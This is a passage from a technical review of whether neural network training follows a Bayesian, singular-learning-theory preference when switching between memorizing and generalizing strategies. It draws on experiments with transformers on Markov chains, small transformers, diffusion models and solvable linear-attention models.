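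Making the whole network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference from 64 to 1,024. Every network in this comparison had the same total computation, so the wider ones trained for fewer steps. When Park and colleagues instead trained all sizes for 10,000 steps, larger networks did better on new chains. Whether width appears to favour memorization therefore depends on whether total computation or the number of training steps is held constant.

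With two symbols instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even at T = 2,048. Park and colleagues conclude that such chains are easy to store, but the result may reflect the measurement more than the networks. A two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, so roughly fifteen of the 2,048 stored chains would still fit a full context about equally well. The memorizing and generalizing predictors then give nearly the same output, which makes it hard to tell which one a network uses.

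### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for changes during training without first listing strategies. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and examined what had changed between boundaries. They studied a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on a public text collection, and a regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters that received a new task with every sequence.

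| Network | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| | 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences of tokens and starts to use position |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and improves at in-context learning |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the context and predicts about zero |
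| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns in-context regression |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalization weights go to zero |

Both networks also had a final stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. The earlier stages recurred in five runs with different starting weights. Curvature measures missed three of the four boundaries in the regression network, so the LLC adds information. The boundaries still depend on how one smooths the curve and how flat a plateau has to be to count.

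The language model learned token pairs within 900 steps and completed its induction heads many thousands of steps later. This order raises the same problem as unigram retrieval. The vocabulary of 5,000 tokens allows 25 million pairs, about eight times the number of parameters. Even if only a small share of the pairs matter, a table of them is much longer than the copying rule behind induction heads, so a learner with a prior based on program length would adopt the copying rule very early. Either the relevant complexity is that of the wiring, or the order reflects how fast gradient descent learns each part.

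The LLC also fell while the previous-token heads formed and in both late stages of the regression network, which kept improving on typical sequences during those late stages. From the start, the posterior odds favour a solution that is both more accurate and simpler, unless the bounded terms outweigh its advantage. If its loss is 0.001 nats lower and its LLC is 10 lower, its advantage after a million examples is about 1,140 nats, and only bounded terms of that size could outweigh it.

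Hoogland and colleagues call these declines an open problem. They note that lowering the LLC at constant loss also lowers the free energy, so the direction of the change agrees with the theory but its timing does not. They conjecture that the shrinking normalization weights explain part of the decline in the regression network, because the output stops depending on many of the other parameters.

They also trained regression networks on finite sets of tasks. Early in training, the networks' predictions were closer to those made with the mean of the training tasks than to zero. So even the first strategy is specific to the training set, though it stores only one vector. This agrees with Turnbull and Simon's analysis of kernel regression, in which predicting with the mean of the training tasks comes before ridge regression.

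### Memorization time in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Suppose that a noisy image z is a training image scaled by a factor a, plus Gaussian noise of variance s². For a training set x₁, …, x_n, the lowest possible training loss comes from the estimate

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_{i} q_i\,x_i}{\sum_{i} q_i},\qquad q_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-a\,x_i\rVert^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

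The memorizing predictor is dMMSE with images in place of task vectors. A model that implemented it exactly would reproduce its training images. The generalizing predictor is the best denoiser for all images of the same kind, and nobody has a formula for it for images such as faces.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey images of faces. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the set's size, while the models began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the set. The two times coincide at roughly 330 images, and with larger sets there is a period in which the model generates good new faces without copying. The training and test losses separated before copying began, after a number of steps that also grew in proportion to the number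 of training images. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) likewise report that the number of steps before memorization begins grows about linearly with the size of the training set.

A memorizing cost proportional to n seems to explain this. Let c be the cost of storing one image in nats, ΔL the loss gap per noisy image, and B the number of images in a training step. After s steps, the log odds of memorizing are sBΔL − cn, so the switch comes at

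$$s^{*}=\frac{c\,n}{B\,\Delta L}.$$

The loss gap should hardly depend on n. At low noise, a noisy version of a training image is almost always closest to its original, because images with 1,024 pixels lie far apart. If B is fixed, the switch therefore comes at a time proportional to n, as it does in the experiments.

The explanation fails when every step uses the whole training set. Then B = n, and the formula gives s* = c/ΔL, which does not depend on n. Bonnaire and colleagues trained this way and still found that memorization time was proportional to n. Keeping the Bayesian formula would require assuming that each step provides the same amount of evidence regardless of how many images it uses, so "evidence" would no longer refer to data.

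The other two versions of the theory make less definite predictions. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, which counts steps, a complexity gap that grows like n^β and a constant loss gap give a switching time proportional to n^(β/(1−α)). This is linear only if β equals 1 − α. In the free-energy formula, a fixed LLC per stored image would make the time grow slightly faster than n. If B stays fixed, a training set 64 times as large would delay the onset by a factor of about 79, which would be hard to distinguish from linear growth.

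Gradient descent explains the linear law without any complexity penalty. Each image contributes 1/n of the average loss, so the gradient towards storing its particular details is proportional to 1/n, and storing them takes a number of steps proportional to n, whatever the batch size. Bonnaire and colleagues derive this for random-feature networks, where the learning speeds fall into two groups. The speeds in one group do not depend on n and correspond to generalization. The other group corresponds to memorization, and its slowest speeds are proportional to 1/n when the network has many more features than there are images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives a similar scaling argument for kernel methods. As in Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks, there is no separate solution for training to switch to.

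The effect of network width also favors an explanation in terms of speed. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, and each doubling of the width halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the time before the networks began copying training images. If extra width mainly made training images easier to store, the time before copying should have fallen by more than the time to good images. But they tested only three widths, and the networks were all small by current standards.

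### When nobody can list the strategies

Memorization is the easiest strategy to study in such cases because its formula follows from the training set. Researchers can measure how closely a network matches it without knowing how the network generalizes, but they cannot calculate a loss gap without the other strategy's loss. There can also be more than one other strategy. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* finds that, on artificial data with a hierarchical grammar, models with moderate training sets learned only the lowest levels of the grammar before they began to memorize, while models with larger sets learned the whole grammar first.

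A two-strategy account can also miss an intermediate kind of output. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, sorted images from diffusion models into three types: copies of training images, new images, and images that resembled no training image but that the model repeatedly generated in close variants. The share of the third type rose and then fell as the training set grew, peaking at the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. Pham varied the size of the training set rather than the training time, so the result does not establish that a network passes through an intermediate phase as it trains.

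Fitting a weighted average of candidate algorithms can show that a candidate is wrong, but it can't make up for a missing one. When Park and colleagues added four arbitrary predictors to their list, the fit gave those predictors weights near zero. Weights fitted on training chains also predicted how well the networks would do on new chains, though the networks always did slightly better than predicted. This difference would arise if the networks relied less on their stored chains when the context looked unfamiliar, which a fixed set of weights can't represent.

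The stage boundaries found by Hoogland and colleagues could be used for a test that doesn't need a list of candidate strategies. The free-energy formula predicts a crossover from the differences in loss and local learning coefficient (LLC) between the plateaus before and after a stage. These predictions could be compared with the observed steps in the existing training runs. The LLC estimates would have to be accurate in size as well as in rank, which is doubtful given the sampler's coarse resolution.

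Much larger models have so far been tested only after training. Park and colleagues gave sequences from random ten-state chains, written as digits, to Meta's Llama 3.1 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The accuracy of all three fell between that of unigram and bigram inference, and it rose with model size. Stating in the prompt that the sequence was Markovian substantially improved the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The models therefore use transitions to some extent, but testing a single checkpoint doesn't show which strategy they used earlier in training.

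At 300 steps per training image, the linear law predicts that a large diffusion model would need 30 billion steps to start memorizing 100 million images. The figure of 300 comes from small greyscale images of faces, though, and is unlikely to hold for large models. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* treats this delay as largely explaining why practical models do not memorize. However, earlier studies that Bonnaire and colleagues cite extracted some training images from the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E. Duplicates could reconcile the two findings, since an image that occurs a thousand times in the training set counts a thousand times in the loss. The Bayesian account also predicts that models memorize duplicates early, because storing the image once reduces the loss on every copy.

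## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian preference

Watanabe's theorem is about a posterior, but a training run follows a single path, so the theorem doesn't imply that training visits regions in the order the posterior favours them. To test whether it does, we must first decide how much data a given amount of training corresponds to.

### What takes the place of n

In the posterior odds, n is the number of independent examples. In a training run, n could correspond to the number of distinct examples, examples seen (counting repeats) or training steps. Carroll and colleagues drew new sequences at every step, so their networks never saw a repeat. Chen and colleagues trained their toy network for 4,500 passes over the same 1,000 examples. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained every network for 50,000 steps and varied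 only the number of distinct examples.

| Experiment | Distinct examples | Examples seen | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | 153.6 million | 153.6 million | 150,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, toy network | 1,000 | 4.5 million | 225,000 |
| Chan and colleagues, labelling | 64 to about 1 million | 1.6 million | 50,000 |

The task in the last row was to label a noisy vector from one of ten classes, five common and five rare, with one labelled example as context. At test time, the researchers swapped the labels among the classes, so labels stored during training gave wrong answers. In-context learning weakened as the number of distinct examples grew. Every network trained for the same number of steps and saw the same total number of examples, so neither can explain the change. This supports the textbook reading of n as the number of distinct examples.

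That reading cannot be the whole answer, because networks also change strategy while the training set stays fixed, as in grokking.

Training time can also act like data, as a simple case shows. Suppose the excess loss along one direction in parameter space is ½Λ(z − z\*)², and training starts at z = 0. After time t (steps multiplied by the learning rate), gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−Λt) of the distance to z\*. For a Bayesian learner with n examples and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 centred on zero, the posterior mean has covered a fraction nΛ/(nΛ + 1). With Λ = 0.01, gradient descent has covered 63% of the distance at t = 100, and the posterior mean has covered 50% at n = 100. As t or n grows, both learners fit steep directions before flat ones. This correspondence holds within one valley of the loss, but it gives no rule for a jump between two valleys, which is what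 internal model selection describes.

### Posterior and training in one small network

The toy network of Chen and colleagues has only six inputs and two hidden numbers, so they could both sample its posterior and train it by gradient descent. The posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at 600 to 700 examples. The researchers trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch, here 20 examples. They started each run near a square, in which four arrows represent four of the inputs, so that it would pass through poor solutions early on.

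During training, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The levels matched the losses of solutions the researchers had derived on paper, and the same family of solutions dominates the posterior. Fewer than ten of 30 runs moved from one solution to another, and in those runs the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) rose whenever the loss dropped. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples, settled at the same levels. Training and the posterior therefore favour the same family of solutions, and both move from high loss and low complexity towards low loss and high complexity.

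Gradient training and the Bayesian posterior differ on particular transitions. None of the training runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that is the most distinctive change in the posterior. For the 1,000 examples used in the runs, the free energy formula and the researchers' estimate of its constant terms make the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the change may also happen in training, but with a low probability per step.

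Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to a variant in which the unused input has a small positive bias. The variant lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618 and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5. By the same formula, the two solutions become equally probable only at about 1,600 examples. With 1,000, the pentagon is still about 30 times as probable, so these runs moved to the less probable solution. The estimate of the constant terms is rough, and a better one could change the factor of 30. The absence of the hexagon is firmer evidence that training departs from the Bayesian preference, since the posterior samples confirm that the hexagon should dominate.

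Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that for every transition in training, the posterior makes a transition between the same two solutions at some n. That n need not equal the size of the training set, and the two solutions need not dominate the posterior when their odds cross. The move from the pentagon to its variant therefore counts as a success for the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues find likely antecedents for all the transitions they saw except two between variants of the square, where the predicted crossing comes at so few examples that the answer depends on errors in the LLC.

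If the constant terms are equal, the hypothesis requires only that the loss falls and the LLC rises. Training lowers the loss anyway, so the hypothesis's only substantive claim is that complexity, as measured by the LLC, rises. Hoogland and colleagues saw stages in which the loss and the LLC fell together, which is a problem for this claim because, with equal constant terms, such a change has no crossing that could be its antecedent.

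### Gradient descent as a sampler

Researchers compared SGD with Bayesian sampling long before they applied the free energy formula to transient solutions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) treats SGD with a constant learning rate as a random process that moves towards an optimum and then fluctuates around it. With a suitable learning rate, the distribution of the parameters it visits approximates the posterior. This result only describes the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it does not show which of two optima a network will reach.

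*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition under which SGD would follow the Bayesian preference more closely. If the noise in the gradients were equally strong in all directions and never changed, SGD would simulate Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. In the long run, it would visit each minimum with a probability proportional to the evidence for it, as the free energy comparison requires. Real networks don't meet this condition, because the noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples and vanishes once a network fits every example exactly.

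Meeting the condition is not enough if a high-loss barrier separates the two solutions. With n training examples, Langevin dynamics that samples the posterior takes a time of roughly e^(nB) to cross a barrier B nats per example above the starting loss. For B = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. More data strengthens the posterior's preference for the better solution but also makes the barrier slower to cross. The noise in SGD depends on the batch size and learning rate instead of n, so SGD may cross sooner, but then it isn't sampling the posterior.

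*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes the most direct comparison of outcomes. It estimates the probability that a network trained to zero error learns a particular function, and compares this with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two probabilities correlate closely across standard networks and datasets, and both are concentrated on a tiny fraction of functions. The choice of optimizer has only second-order effects. The paper concludes that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from the network, not from SGD.

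This is good evidence about where training ends when many functions fit the data perfectly, but it is less relevant to transient solutions. The comparison covers only functions with zero training error, whereas ridge has a higher loss than the lowest the network could reach. It also covers only finished networks, so it doesn't show what they computed earlier in training.

Other results limit this agreement. The critical dataset size in the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues varied with the starting weights, and the toy network never reached the hexagon in training. The posterior does not depend on the starting weights or on the path training takes from them.

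Even if training outcomes matched the posterior perfectly, the posterior alone would not predict when a network switches strategies, because it doesn't depend on the learning rate. Predicting the switching step therefore requires a separate account of training speed, such as the exponent α that Wurgaft and colleagues fit.

### Criticism of singular learning theory

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. He says a learner's bias comes from its prior and its *parameter-function map*, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and that the theory abstracts away from both. He accepts the theory's treatment of networks as Bayesian learners because he considers gradient descent empirically close to Bayesian sampling.

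He illustrates this with a learner that has 15 parameters and computes

$$f(x)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3\,x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4 .$$

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that the learner favours the complicated functions over the simple ones, because its parameters can move in more directions without changing the complicated functions.

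A commenter doubted the ranking, and Watanabe's rule confirms the doubt. Once the data determine all five coefficients, each adds one half to the LLC, whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so the LLC is 5/2 for all five functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, which gives the constant function a slight advantage. The example fails, but the general point stands, as the one-parameter model of Lau and colleagues shows. In that model, a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function.

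Defenders in the discussion accepted much of this. One of them thought the theory came close to explaining how a network with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He saw its value in explaining phase transitions, and Skalse agreed that it might do well there and perhaps also with grokking. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested listing what people want from the theory alongside its current claims, and added that Skalse's preferred explanation could itself count as learning theory for singular models.

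The defenders were more worried than Skalse, the critic, about the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. One wrote that he probably saw a larger gap than Skalse did. Another argued that explaining why networks sometimes memorize modular addition requires recognizing that SGD and Bayesian learning are very different. The grokking calculation supports this argument, because a network can still use the memorized table when the rule's description is thousands of bits shorter.

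The objection about the parameter-function map matters less for transient solutions than for generalization. To explain the order in which two strategies appear, researchers need the loss and the LLC of each in one architecture, and they can try to measure these without a theory of which functions networks find simple. The formula's reliance on infinite data matters more. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the approximation's error at finite data can be very large in a high-dimensional network, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. The formula's success at about 600 examples in a network with 18 parameters is therefore weak evidence that it works for a transformer with 2.65 million.

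### Accounts based on training dynamics

Three accounts of strategy switching start from the training process instead of a posterior.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the task diversity threshold by which of two circuits the network learns first. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 vectors, each randomly labeled +1 or −1, followed by one of those vectors without its label. The network can copy the label from the context or store all T labels. The time to learn copying is proportional to the context length N, and the time to store the labels is proportional to about T^0.7. Both circuits learn from the same remaining loss, so if the network stores the labels first, no loss remains to train the copying circuit. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold for T proportional to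 N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41.

Several of Nguyen and Reddy's results differ from what posterior odds would give. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on the attention's starting strength, so in about 250 runs near the threshold of roughly 10,000 labels, some networks learned to copy early and others never did. A posterior sampler could also give mixed results at a crossover, but they would not depend on the starting weights. In another test, every context contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. This changes neither the lowest loss each strategy can reach nor the number of labels to store, but far fewer networks learned to copy. Nguyen and Reddy had predicted this because an unequal mix of labels initially drives learning of the copying circuit.

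The clearest conflict with the Bayesian preference is in their simplified model, where copying depends on two adjustable numbers and either strategy can bring the loss close to zero. Storing 1,000 random labels takes at least 1,000 bits, so the posterior should favour copying at T = 1,000 and at every larger T. But at values of T well below the threshold, the networks memorized and never learned to copy. As in grokking, they adopted the strategy that was faster to learn, although a simpler one fitted equally well. Above the threshold, the model's behaviour matches the Bayesian account. Copying persisted, as the posterior odds imply when the two losses are equal, unless weight decay acted on the attention circuit.

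A threshold can reflect speed or capacity, depending on the setting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes two thresholds in transformers trained on Markov chains. The lower one reflects speed, because memorization slows down as T grows while the generalizing circuit forms at about the same time for every T. The other depends on the model. The paper reports a similar pattern in diffusion models, where memorization disappears beyond a limit that depends on the network.

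Chan and colleagues' account is closer to Bayesian selection. They analyse a model with a table of stored answers, a predictor that uses the context, and a gate that chooses between the two for each input. They bound the model's *regret*, which is its total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bound holds for ordinary gradient methods. The best choice for an input is the predictor with the lower total loss on it so far. That total is a prequential code length, the quantity that Marty and colleagues compared. For an exact Bayesian learner, it equals the negative log evidence.

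The gate, however, decides separately for each input. With ten possible labels, the table's extra loss on one input totals about 4.5 ln N_x nats after N_x appearances, which is the BIC penalty for nine free probabilities. If the context predictor loses 0.1 nats more per example than a perfect table, the table has the lower total loss after about 250 appearances. An input that makes up 18% of the data reaches that count after about 1,400 examples, and one that makes up 2% after about 12,500. Between those two points, the same network should use the table for the common input and the context predictor for the rare one. The transformers of Chan and colleagues also used both strategies, losing in-context learning earlier on common classes than on rare ones. They kept it longer with 95 rare classes than with five, and never lost it when the inputs were noisy enough to make stored labels unreliable.

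Chan and colleagues leave open the case in which both strategies can reach the same loss, which is where the race described by Nguyen and Reddy differs from the posterior. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, Google's 1.8-billion-parameter language model, on eight questions about where certain people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always answered with the city given in the prompt. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the memorized city instead. This is consistent with a gate that weighs stored knowledge against context, but it would also be consistent with most other accounts.

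Singh and colleagues' account differs from the Bayesian one on early training, because in their networks the faster strategy cannot appear without the slower one. The two accounts are consistent on the long-run outcome. When the labelled image in the context was identical to the query image, the bias towards the slower strategy disappeared and in-context learning persisted. An exact match should let a network copy the label without error, so storing labels would no longer lower the loss and the posterior odds would not favour switching.

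The regret analysis offers a possible mechanism for the Bayesian preference, because it derives a preference for lower total loss from gradient updates, without sampling from a posterior. The other two accounts compete with the Bayesian one over early training, when learning speeds and shared circuits determine which strategies a network finds at all. They become hard to distinguish from the Bayesian account when the slower strategy has a lasting advantage in loss. In the regression problem, ridge is both simpler and faster to learn, so its early appearance is consistent with either explanation. Tasks in which the simpler strategy is slower to learn can separate the two explanations. In grokking and the copying task, the clearest such cases available, the faster strategy came first.

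### A model with a known posterior

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, study a case where both the training path and the posterior can be calculated. They train a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual normalization of attention weights, on noiseless in-context regression using T prompts, each with its own task vector. The network's prediction is linear in the trainable weights, so the squared loss with weight decay is quadratic in them. The weights then approach their final value exponentially in each direction, at a rate set by the curvature in that direction.

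When they add random noise to gradient descent, the weights settle into the distribution proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the average loss including weight decay and β is the inverse of the noise strength. The free energy of this distribution gives the expected training loss as

$$\langle L\rangle = L_{\min}+\frac{M}{2\beta},$$

where M is the number of weights. With ten-dimensional inputs, M is 110, and at β = 1,000 the noise adds 0.055 to the loss. Multiplying this by β gives 55, half the number of weights, as the LLC of a regular model should be. The predicted training and test losses agreed very well with simulations at all the values of T, context length and input dimension tested.

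The network memorizes when T is small. With 10 prompts, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on new tasks rose, and with 100 prompts both fell. The free energy also predicted where these curves levelled off in training without noise.

In this model, β multiplies the loss in place of the n in the ordinary posterior. Because L is an average, adding prompts changes the shape of the loss but not its weight relative to complexity. Further training doesn't change that weight either. If something similar held in a network with two competing solutions, the noise level would determine which one the network ends up with. In the earlier example with an LLC gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.05, the crossover would come at β ≈ 9,100, so a network trained at β = 1,000 would stay with the simpler solution however long it trained. This could partly explain why ridge persists at high T, and why lowering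 the learning rate, which reduces the noise, can move networks closer to full memorization, as Wurgaft and colleagues found. Nobody has tested this, and the noise in SGD isn't uniform, as the calculation assumes it is.

The model can't show a switch between solutions, because a quadratic bowl has only one minimum, but it does show how training can fail to reach a posterior even without barriers. Without weight decay and with 100 trainable weights, some directions are completely flat if there are fewer than 100 prompts. The weights drift along these directions indefinitely, so they never settle into a distribution. With exactly 100 prompts, the smallest curvature is about 10⁻⁷, so the weights would take a training time of around 10⁷ to settle, a hundred times as long as the simulations of Bai and Huang.
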